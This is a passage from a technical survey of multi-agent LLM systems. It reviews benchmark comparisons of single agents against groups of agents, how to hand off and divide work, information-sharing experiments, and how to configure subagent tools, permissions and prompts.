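|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, the models had almost no room to reason. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent had the highest average, although three of the groups came close at 10,000. It also used fewer tokens than the groups, and could do so because the budget was only a cap. Debate did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the table. On the harder question set with 5,000 tokens, debate scored 5 points more than the single agent, which Tran and Kiela treat as within the uncertainty.

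The errors show an advantage and a drawback of using several agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the sequence of agents correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, and the single agent correctly answered 124 that the sequence got wrong. The sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and sometimes found an answer that the single agent had missed. However, for 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final reply.

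Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six frameworks that automatically design or select a group of agents. They compared these with repeated sampling, a simpler method in which the same model answers five times and the most common answer is used. The tests covered science questions, advanced mathematics, software repair and web research. Repeated sampling usually scored higher, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The groups gained significantly only on the mathematics, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

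Many of these groups hardly divided the work. The AFlow framework produced 14 final designs, half of which ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, agents with different roles agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and in more than 90% with GPT-5. Giving every agent the same generic role worked slightly better than giving them expert roles (54.4% compared with 53.4%). The results are therefore stronger evidence against these frameworks than against dividing work in general.

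*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six other published group designs with a single agent, using the same software, BenchAgent, for all of them. All used GPT-4.1 on the same 3,302 tasks, mostly in reasoning, programming and following instructions, and the researchers ran everything three times. The single agent averaged 76.7%. Only EvoAgent, which repeatedly revises its agents' prompts, did better, scoring 79.7% with 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points less than the single agent.

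Most of EvoAgent's lead came from a 16-point gain on one reasoning benchmark, and it lost 12 points on competition mathematics. Token use also varied, from a third of the single agent's total to more than four times as much. In ChatEval, the design that used the most tokens, the agents often abandoned correct answers after discussion. In a sample of 371 school mathematics problems, they changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to correct ones.

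### Tasks that require many actions

Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 260 configurations. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, though one model was no longer available for the last two. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of group. In the first, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. The second had an orchestrator with subagents, the third had peers that debated, and the fourth combined the second and third.

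The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the groups.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
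| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The peers gained 9.2% on web research and 5.6% on office tasks. Across all benchmarks and groups, the average change was −0.3%.

The agents' records show why the two extremes occurred. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. An orchestrator gave these steps to separate agents, one of which checked an inventory that all of them could already see. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The single agent did these tasks one at a time and covered less.

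Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as equal, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per run. But the settings they list allow a single agent 10 steps, while three subagents under an orchestrator could take up to 45 in total. The groups averaged 11 to 44 turns, and the single agent averaged 7. If the extra turns gave the groups an advantage, the results where they did worse than the single agent are better established than the results where they did better. The software and command-line results are also rough, because each rests on only 20 tasks.

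Kim and colleagues report that groups are at a greater disadvantage on tasks with many tools, but the evidence is weak. The number of tools varies only between benchmarks, which gives just six values to compare. Once the analysis treats results from the same benchmark as related, the effect is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.205; the usual threshold is 0.05). The peers also beat the single agent on office tasks, which had the most tools (16).

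Results are also mixed on GAIA, a test that involves searching, reading files and using tools. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, a group of agents called Jarvis solved 46.7% of GAIA's 165 tasks, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. EvoAgent did slightly worse than the single agent. Each figure comes from one run. The June 2026 abstract of *Do More Agents Help?* reports 66.7% for a system in the style of Claude Code that creates agents as it works. That system ran on separate software, which could account for much of its lead.

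### When one agent already does well

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents help less, and eventually do harm, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since a better single agent leaves fewer failures to correct, while the group still uses tokens to coordinate.

They call this their most robust result, but part of the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The term that remains significant in the stricter analysis shows only that scores are higher on tasks where the single agent does well. The term for falling returns from extra agents is not significant (p = 0.105). Results from software repair and command-line work are better support, because the 45% rule agreed with them in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Exceptions include the peers' gain on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

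The researchers combined these patterns in an equation. It predicts a system's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. They report a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, and say the equation identifies the best of the five designs 87% of the time. These figures measure different things. $R^2$ depends on how close the predictions come to the actual success rates:

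$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the success rate of configuration $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average success rate. Cross-validation means fitting the equation to four-fifths of the configurations, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every configuration has been used for testing. An $R^2$ of 0.373 means the squared errors are 37% smaller than those from always guessing the average.

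To choose a design, the equation only has to rank the options correctly. Suppose it predicts 50% for one agent and 60% for a group, and the true rates are 30% and 40%. Both predictions are 20 points too high, but the group is still the right choice. A random choice would be right 20% of the time, and a choice based only on the model's capability would be right 54% of the time.

The 87% applies to new configurations on the same benchmarks, which probably don't include a developer's own task. The equation also did badly on three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3. It wrongly predicted that the hybrid group would be best for each of them. The measures of coordination add little to its predictions, since a version with only model ability, tools and number of agents has an $R^2$ of 0.360.

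In January 2026, Kim and colleagues described an earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks and an $R^2$ of 0.513. The latest version adds software repair and command-line work, and its lower $R^2$ suggests that the original equation fitted its four benchmarks better than it fits agent tasks in general. The 87% figure and the largest loss stayed the same, and the largest gain changed by only a tenth of a point. On the original four benchmarks, groups that needed more coordination did significantly worse as the number of tools rose, but the effect is not significant across all six (p = 0.211).

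### What error amplification measures

Both versions of the study give an "error amplification" of 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for subagents under an orchestrator. In their January account, Kim and colleagues define this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The 17.2 cannot mean that separate agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks.

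Kim and colleagues explain in the latest version that the number estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The ratio of failure rates is far smaller. Separate agents failed on 63% of tasks, 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and groups with an orchestrator failed almost exactly as often as the single agent. Error amplification also had no significant effect on success after the researchers accounted for the other coordination measures.

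Central checking still seems to catch some mistakes. Separate agents lost track of an earlier fact at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for agents with an orchestrator. But the separate agents' answers were not compared, by vote or any other method, so the result is weak evidence about groups that do compare answers.

### Whether a group can replace a larger model

Żywot, Chen and colleagues, in the ICLR 2026 study of small agents discussed earlier, found that several cheap models can do the work of an expensive one on some tool-heavy tasks. But in tests of their automated frameworks, Jwalapuram and colleagues found that GPT-5 with repeated sampling reliably beat groups of GPT-4o agents and used less than half as many tokens. Both results can be true, because the tasks and the group designs differed.

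The studies also disagree about where to put the stronger model. Żywot and colleagues found that the orchestrator's capacity mattered most. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, groups with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did slightly better than the reverse, scoring 42% against 37% with Claude models, 23% against 18% with Gemini, and 21% against 19% with GPT-5 models. Differences of 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence against giving the orchestrator the better model.

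### A division designed by experts

The largest gain from dividing a task came when Jwalapuram and colleagues designed the division themselves. They created 588 problems, each with a month of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The model had to work out when each investor could reach a target profit or loss, and then which investor reached it first or last. Each investor's case is independent until the final comparison, and most of the price table is irrelevant to any one case.

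In the expert design, one agent turns the problem into a structured list. Ordinary code then starts a separate chain for each investor, in which one agent extracts the relevant prices and another does the calculation. The code compares the results and picks the winner. Accuracy with GPT-5 rose from 57.0% with repeated sampling to 96.5%, at a similar cost. OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120B) improved from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o did not improve, because its agents still made too many errors in finding prices and calculating.

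The automated frameworks did much worse on the same problems. Their best result with GPT-5 was 6 points above repeated sampling, at 1.9 times the cost. A good division of the work can therefore improve results a great deal, but current software rarely produces one.

The researchers built the task to suit a group, so the result shows what is possible rather than typical. Ordinary code also did the coordination and final comparison for the group, whereas the single agent had to do both itself. A single agent that wrote and ran its own code might have closed part of the gap. The experiment does not separate the benefit of using code from the benefit of shorter contexts.

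### Results on newer models

The three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on web research all did better in a group. The best group raised GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2, the strongest alone, gained least, which is consistent with the 45% rule. Tran and Kiela tested several Gemini versions with unlimited thinking on multi-step questions without tools. The single agent and the sequence of agents both improved with newer versions, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

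*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports less favorable results for groups of agents on long tasks. It compares one agent with four multi-agent systems, using GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash, on 48 new business and software tasks whose parts depend on one another. The table shows the average share of the work each system completed.

| System | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|
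| One agent | 17.7% | 21.9% |
| Meta-Team | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Superagent | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| Magentic-One | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| AOrchestra | 5.4% | 6.0% |

The single agent clearly beat three of the four groups with both models. Meta-Team did somewhat better than the single agent, but no system finished more than 3 of the 48 tasks. All systems had the same token caps. Each ran only once, with the models' thinking mode off, so the small differences may not hold up in further tests.

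The strongest recent result for groups of agents comes from scientific data analysis. On 492 queries in *ST-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 alone scored 11.0 out of 100, and nine of ten groups scored higher, up to 32.0. The groups gained mainly because they produced a usable result more often. When only usable results are compared, the best groups met about the same share of the scientific targets as the single agent. The researchers had trained the groups' workflows, which may explain part of the gain.

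### Which tasks gain from several agents

Groups gained most on work that splits into separate parts, each returning a short result. One part might cover a single company's filings or a single investor's trades. Standard benchmarks contain little work of this kind. Chen and colleagues sampled 50 tasks each from GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, and found that 98% of the tasks in each sample were either a single piece of work or mostly a series of steps. That may be why groups gained so little on software repair.

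Dividing sequential work among agents can still help. The ledgers that Anchan and Sen used were sequential too, and dividing them helped because the context grew long and a short note was enough for each handoff. Crafting a Minecraft item takes only a few turns, so the context stays short and switching to a new agent does almost nothing to reduce it.

The subject of a task is a poor guide. Kim and colleagues found their largest gain in financial analysis, but on the finance tasks in *MAC-Bench* the single agent beat every group with both models. Those tasks had parts that depended on one another, whereas the earlier ones split into separate lines of research. (*MAC-Bench* has only eight finance tasks, so this is suggestive at best.)

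Most of the numbers come from outdated models. Anthropic's 90.2% comes from Claude 4 models, BenchAgent's main results from GPT-4.1, and most of the other comparisons from GPT-5 or its contemporaries. Better models could favor either one agent or several. They succeed more often alone, so a group can add less, but they may also work better in a group, as GPT-5 did in the expert design where GPT-4o failed. The pattern across types of task is therefore more likely to last than a specific threshold such as 45%.

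## Dividing the work and the information

A developer can divide a job among several agents in two main ways. Dividing by type of work gives each agent a role, such as planner, programmer, tester or reviewer, and the same piece of work passes through all of them. Dividing by information gives each agent one part of the job along with everything that part requires, so the agent that writes a feature also plans and tests it. Many systems mix the two. The share-price experiment, for instance, first divided the problem by investor, then divided each investor's case by type of work.

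### Job titles or separate information

Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information it requires and reports that teams frequently get this choice wrong. Its main reason is that successive stages of the same work need much the same knowledge. An agent that only writes tests has no record of why the programming agent handled an odd case as it did, and a review agent has no record of the approaches the programming agent tried and dropped. Both depend on messages for that information, so a single feature incurs the overhead of a handoff several times.

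In one of Anthropic's experiments, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic doesn't name the task, give the totals or report whether the software came out worse, so the experiment is useful mainly as a warning about token use.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct test of job titles. Groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told only in general terms to form teams. Others were given specific teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third version, an agent designated as chief executive assigned work to all the others. The instructions made little difference. Because the games were bad in all three versions, the test shows little about which organization is best, but job titles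 clearly weren't enough to produce a good game.

Lin (2026) makes the best case for separate roles, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Lin, who works on the programming tool Cursor, describes a system in which planner agents never write code and worker agents never plan. A single agent on a large project has to hold the overall goal and the current detail in one context, and Lin thinks this is why such agents drift. Separating the roles keeps the planner's context from filling up with code and lets each worker use its whole context for one narrow piece of the project.

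Each role can also use a different model. Lin's agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from 835 pages of documentation. With GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the run cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Both versions eventually passed every test in a suite the agents had no information about.

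These figures are good evidence for using cheap workers, but they don't show that separating planning from coding beats a single agent, because Lin compared groups with other groups and graded the two solo runs only informally. The planners also split the database into pieces before assigning it, so the workers were largely divided by information as well.

Anthropic's guides are not entirely consistent on this point. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends separate agents for design, implementation and testing, with explicit handoffs, so that material from one stage does not distract the next. The other guide lists this same division as a problem. The Claude Code guide adds, however, that one session is usually cleaner when each step needs the full output of the step before. The two guides can be reconciled if the handoff is a short specification that contains everything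 the next stage needs. Such a specification is plausible for a routine web form, but much less so for a feature whose design changes as the programmer learns more about the code.

Separate roles make the most sense when they need different information or incompatible instructions. Anthropic's example is a compliance checker, which has to apply rules rigidly, and a brainstorming agent, which should not. A reviewer can benefit from having less information, because it doesn't start with the programmer's assumptions.

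### Agents that make conflicting decisions

Dividing by information creates a different danger, that the subagents' work may not fit together. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, uses this danger to argue against multi-agent systems in general. Suppose an orchestrator has to produce a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that looks out of place and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

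Yan thinks that sending both subagents the user's original request is not enough, because a real request is often a long conversation with tool results in between, and any detail may affect what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore to share the full record of what each agent has done. Even then, the bird and the background may clash in visual style, because each agent makes choices that the request doesn't cover, and two agents working at the same time cannot see each other's choices. This leads to the second principle, that actions carry implicit decisions and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. Yan advised developers to rule out, by default, any design that breaks either principle. For most work, that leaves a single agent, with a separate model to compress its history when the task is very long.

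The game is an invented example, and Yan gives no measurements. Following the first principle also removes one of the main reasons for dividing the work, because agents that all receive one another's full histories have contexts about as long as a single agent's.

The second principle has better support, because Lin observed the same fault on a large scale. In an earlier version of Cursor's system, planners with no information about each other built the same component in different ways. One run produced 54 code packages, including three for SQL, the database's query language. It also accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, or clashing changes to the same file, before the team paused it. In the revised system, planners make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. The same model then produced nine packages and fewer than 1,000 conflicts. Cursor had also made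 other changes, including replacing the software that merges code, so the shared decisions account for only part of the improvement.

Tests can miss this kind of damage. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both the old and the new system passed the whole test suite, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908, a difference that anyone maintaining the program will notice.

Yan also describes a division of work that developers have mostly given up. In 2024, many programming tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file from that description. The small model often misread the description because of slight ambiguities. Now a single model usually decides on the edit and makes it.

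### What Cognition has said since

Ten months later, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition was using several agents in practice. The objection to many agents writing code in parallel still applied. In the designs that worked best, one agent made all the changes and the others gave advice or criticism. One supporting agent is a reviewer that starts with a clean context and looks only at the proposed change. It finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's proposals, about 58% of them severe, though Yan gives no count of false alarms. Another is a stronger model that the main agent can consult when a problem looks difficult.

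Cognition had also built a manager agent that splits a large task among child agents. This took more work. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had not read, and relied on information that the children did not have. Child agents did not share their discoveries with each other unless Cognition arranged it. Cognition's *Devin can now manage Devins* describes how the manager can read a child's full record and send it corrections during a task, which should help.

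Cognition, which had told developers not to build multi-agent systems, began selling one in November 2026 (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*). The product is a manager that runs a project for days or weeks and divides the work among a team of Devin agents. A customer can ask it, for example, for an Android version of an iPhone app.

This is a smaller reversal than it looks, because the 2025 idea that every decision should belong to one agent seems to survive. The child agents work in parallel, so the rule of one writer can apply only within each piece of a project. It is hard to tell from the launch whether the managed teams avoid conflicting decisions, because Cognition gave figures for use (up tenfold in two weeks among early customers) but not for code quality.

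### What the receiving agent needs

A usable handoff includes:

- The goal, and what the result is for. A subagent that examines login code should look for different things if the plan is to replace the code and not to repair it.
- Decisions already made, with a reason wherever the reason isn't obvious. Otherwise the new agent may reopen them, or contradict them without noticing.
- Open items, including attempts that failed. In the ledger experiment, these were mostly amounts on hold that a later transaction might release.
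- Exact values, such as order numbers, file names, sums of money and error messages. "A timeout of about half a minute" is little use to an agent that has to search a log for "30000 ms".
- The form of the reply. The assignment should specify what to return and how to report what is missing.

Cognition's manager agents showed that more detailed instructions are not always better. An orchestrator that has not read the code should pass on the decisions it has actually made and leave the method to the agent that will read the code.

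The sender also has to choose how much of its own material to pass on.

| What to pass | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | The sender can tell which facts matter, and most of the text is irrelevant | The summary omits a fact that matters later |
| The complete history | The receiver has to judge what matters | A long context, and the sender's assumptions along with it |
| A reference to a stored file | The material is long or has to stay exact | The receiver never opens the file, or opens an outdated version |

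Summaries work well for lookups, such as looking up the order record in the support example. Anthropic finds that a separate context helps most when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, the main task needs few of them, and the criteria for what to extract are clear.

Sending the complete history is better when the sender can't judge well what is relevant. When Cognition's main agent consults the stronger model, it sends its entire context. Yan found that this worked reasonably well, and that a broad question such as "what should I do?" worked better than a narrow one. A weaker model that is stuck often can't tell which fact the stronger one would need. Yan also had to adjust the stronger model's instructions a little, because it tended to invent theories about files that the main agent had never opened. In that case, the stronger model should tell the main agent to read the file and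 ask again.

References work well for passing code, data and long reports between agents. In Anthropic's research system, subagents can save their work to files and send the lead agent only a pointer, so the text doesn't change as agents pass the pointer along. The lead agent also saves its plan outside its context, because the software cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a company's own system, describes a similar arrangement in which the parent agent chooses which files the subagent can open on each call.

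Attaching references to a short summary lets an agent look up missing details, but the earlier experiments on context compression showed that this only partly makes up for leaving them out. The agent will open a file only if it has some indication that the file matters.

### A poor and a good assignment

In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave its subagents instructions that were too short, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

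For the first of those subagents, a better assignment might read as follows (the details are invented):

> Find out which kinds of chips were in short supply for carmakers in 2021, and what caused each shortage. The finished report, for an investor in car companies, will compare that crisis with supply in 2025. Another agent is covering 2025, so stop at December 2021. Count a chip as short only if a carmaker cut production for lack of it. The user has already excluded trucks. Prefer company filings and trade-association data to news articles, and make 10 to 15 searches. Reply with a table of at most ten rows: chip, carmaker, vehicles lost, cause, and source URL. Copy figures exactly. Below the table, list what you could not find and any fact that might change the comparison with 2025.

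The sentence about the other agent prevents the duplicated searches. The instructions define a shortage and exclude trucks because two subagents might otherwise decide these points differently, which would spoil the comparison. The number of searches follows Anthropic's rule for comparisons, which the company introduced because agents were bad at judging how much effort a question needs.

The final sentence is there because the subagent may find something important that nobody thought to ask for, and the table has no column for it.

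### When one agent has the decisive fact

Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since the 1980s with "hidden profile" tasks. All members receive some shared facts, which favor the wrong option. Each member also receives a private fact, and the private facts together point to the right option. The members aren't told that their information differs.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. They all have the information that West City has hotels with supplies, across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers, through a tunnel. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails. The private facts are:

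- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. The right answer is North Hill, which still has a driveway. None of the four facts looks decisive on its own, so an agent that reports only what seems important may well leave its fact out.

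Across 15 models, groups of agents with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse. Human groups have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, they reached 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact from the start. The models could use a private fact once an agent had mentioned it, but they mostly failed to mention their own facts or ask for those of others.

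Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models in August 2026. In scenarios such as hiring or buying property, groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the best model in the test, chose the right option by majority in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%.

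If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting by coin toss would have reached a correct majority about 31% of the time. Most likely, the facts given to every agent misled the weakest groups, and discussion did not correct them. Anthropic found that more intelligent models did better, but Li and colleagues, who tested older models from four other families, found that neither a model's size nor its individual reasoning ability reliably predicted its group's performance. The score for Mythos 5 suggests that the best models are getting better at sharing information, but about 15 points is still a large drop from dividing up a handful of facts that would fit on one page.

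These percentages don't carry over directly to a system with an orchestrator. The agents in both studies were equals and had no information about how the facts were distributed, whereas a developer who restricts each agent's information knows who has what and can use that knowledge. Li and colleagues found that a simple structured discussion protocol improved results substantially. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a controller to steer the discussion. When the discussion becomes repetitive, the controller prompts the agent that has spoken least for a fact that nobody has shared. When the group agrees too early, it prompts the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. Across 12 models, accuracy was higher than with fixed turns, and sometimes higher than that of agents that had all the evidence. The method tries out several possible messages for each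 one it uses, so it takes a good deal of computation.

The main implication for developers is that they should be much more willing to restrict what fact-gathering agents see than what the deciding agent sees. If all the evidence fits comfortably in one context, one agent should have all of it. If it does not fit, the orchestrator should ask its subagents for facts, especially facts against the leading option, rather than for recommendations or votes, which leave out the evidence behind them. Withholding information for security may still be worth some loss of accuracy.

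### A test for where to divide

Anthropic's examples of good and bad divisions suggest three tests. The parts should share little state, meaning the agents seldom need to change the same files or keep up with the same changing facts. The parts should also have a clear interface, so a developer can write down in advance what will pass between them. Finally, somebody should be able to check each result without seeing how the agent produced it.

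| Division | Shared state | Interface | Check without the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market trends in Asia, market trends in Europe | Almost none | Two reports in the same format | Yes, against the sources |
| A website's pages, the server behind them | Little | A written list of the requests that the server accepts | Yes, by sending those requests |
| Writing a feature, running an existing test suite | Only the finished code | Test results and error messages | Yes |
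| Writing a feature, writing its tests | The design and the reasons for it | Hard to write down in advance | Only partly |
| A game's background, its bird | Visual style, scale and speed | None, unless someone settles these first | Only after combining them |

The last row also shows how to repair a bad boundary. If the orchestrator chooses the style, scale and speed before it starts the subagents, it can put most of what the two parts share into a few lines in both assignments.

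The first check may matter less as models improve. In the game-building experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted by rarely editing one another's files. Sonnet 5 agents got most of theirs accepted even though they worked on shared files. But all the games were poor, so it is too early to rely on this result.

A division can pass all three checks and still fail the user. The reports on Asia and Europe are easy to separate, but if the client wants to know where to build a factory, the answer may depend on a European tariff and an Asian wage figure that the subagents left out as unimportant. Writing out the assignments before building anything is worthwhile, because an assignment that needs most of the sender's history to make sense shows that the boundary is in the wrong place.

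## Setting one agent's instructions, tools and model

Once a developer has decided where to divide a task, they need to define each agent. Small mistakes in a definition can remove the limits it was meant to set. The read-only code reviewer described earlier is an example.

### The definition of a read-only reviewer

Anthropic's documentation also includes a fuller version of this reviewer.

| Part | Value for the reviewer | Effect |
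|---|---|---|
| Name | code-reviewer | Identifies the subagent |
| Description | A code review specialist; "Use immediately after writing or modifying code" | Helps the parent agent decide when to delegate |
| System prompt | Steps, a checklist and a report format | Gives the reviewer its standing instructions |
| Tools | Read, Grep, Glob, Bash | Lets it open files, search them and run commands |
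| Model | inherit | Runs it on the parent's model |
| Permission mode | Not set | Applies the parent's rules on which actions need the user's approval |

Claude Code requires only the name and the description. The parent agent chooses among its subagents by their descriptions, so Anthropic advises developers to say in each description when to use that subagent. "Reviews code for security issues before commits" works better than "security expert". Anthropic also warns that delegation becomes less reliable with too many subagents, and reports that most teams settle on a handful. It gives no measurements for either claim.

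Anthropic calls this reviewer read-only because it lacks the Write and Edit tools. But it has Bash, which can run commands that overwrite or delete files. Only the prompt and the permission rules guard against this. *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own programs on the same software, gives a similar reviewer only Read, Grep and Glob. That reviewer cannot change files, but it also cannot run `git diff`, which shows what a change altered, so the parent has to save the diff to a file or include it in the assignment.

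Removing Bash may not hurt a review agent's performance much. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,800 code changes containing bugs that people had found and fixed. The agents spent most of their turns reading and searching. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, executed code in only 9.7% of its turns. However, the researchers did not test the agents without code execution, and running the code may be the only way to confirm some bugs.

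Other settings can undo the restriction without any warning in the session:

- If the tool list is missing, the reviewer gets nearly all the tools its parent has, including the one for starting further subagents. Claude Code ignores field names it does not recognize, so typing `tool` for `tools` has the same result.
- The `memory` setting lets a reviewer keep notes between sessions. It also switches Write and Edit back on.
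- If the parent is in a mode that accepts file edits automatically, the subagent runs in that mode too, whatever its own file specifies.

### What the reviewer inherits

A subagent starts with a new context, but not an empty one. Anthropic's current documentation gives these rules for a custom subagent:

| Reaches the reviewer | Does not reach it |
|---|---|
| Its own system prompt and details such as the working folder | The parent's system prompt |
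| The assignment that the parent writes | The conversation so far |
| The project's standing instruction files, unless its definition leaves them out | Files the parent has already read |
| A snapshot of the code's status and recent changes | Notes the parent has saved from earlier sessions |
| The full text of any skill named in its definition | Skills the parent has already loaded |
| The parent's model and permission mode, if its definition sets neither | The tool for asking the user a question |

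If the user said earlier that reviewers should ignore a folder of third-party code, the reviewer has no record of it. The parent has to repeat the rule in the assignment, or the developer has to put it in the project's instruction file. The reviewer also cannot ask the user anything, so its prompt should include an instruction to list open questions in its report.

Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that receives the parent's whole conversation, system prompt and tools. The parent does not need to brief a fork on the context, but a fork is no more restricted than its parent, so it is poorly suited to being a reviewer.

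### What to put in the instructions

Anthropic's reviewer prompt opens with a persona, "a senior code reviewer". The rest is a procedure: look at the recent changes, focus on the modified files, work through an eight-item checklist, and sort the findings by priority. Of the two, only the procedure lets a developer check whether the agent did as instructed.

Good evidence supports the use of procedural instructions. Yang, He and colleagues found that prompts encouraging reviewers to explore more of the code improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost 5.55 times as much. For a developer who wants better reviews, it therefore makes sense to try changing the reviewer's prompt before adding a second reviewer.

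A specialized procedure can also make an agent perform worse. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested agents on 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The detection rate of OpenAI's Codex Security plugin was 8.3 percentage points lower than that of the same model in OpenAI's ordinary programming agent, mostly because the plugin sometimes reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent raised the detection rate by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more findings for someone to read.

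Both studies also examined why agents miss bugs. In 68% of the missed security flaws, the agent reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. Other agents trusted a misleading comment or description, or overlooked how the rest of the program used the changed code. A prompt that responds to these errors might read as follows (it is an untested illustration):

> Read the diff in `change.diff`, then each function it alters and the code that calls that function. Treat comments and the author's description as claims to check. For every problem, give the input that triggers it, the line where the code goes wrong, and the requirement it breaks. List at most ten problems, the most severe first. Leave out style issues. Put anything you cannot settle by reading under "Unresolved", with the test that would settle it. If you find nothing, list the files you read.

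A request for "thorough, high-quality feedback" would leave all of these choices to the model.

Duties in one prompt can also conflict. If a prompt includes both "report every possible flaw" and "avoid false alarms", it should specify which matters more. Separate agents may also help. Anthropic recommends them for incompatible instructions but offers no test of this. The best measurements of how instructions interfere with one another come from research on personas.

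### Telling a model that it is an expert

For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned a role, such as "as a data scientist", and made a second version of each without the role. They added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as a word count or a fixed closing phrase. The table shows, in percentage points, how the role changed the scores of five of the eight models.

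| Model | Expert depth | Complete procedure | Following every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

All eight models followed the constraints less often. This result is the most reliable because a program checked the constraints and differences in length did not explain the drop. A language model graded the other two columns. Grades from three other companies' models on a sample confirmed that the effect on depth and procedure was positive overall.

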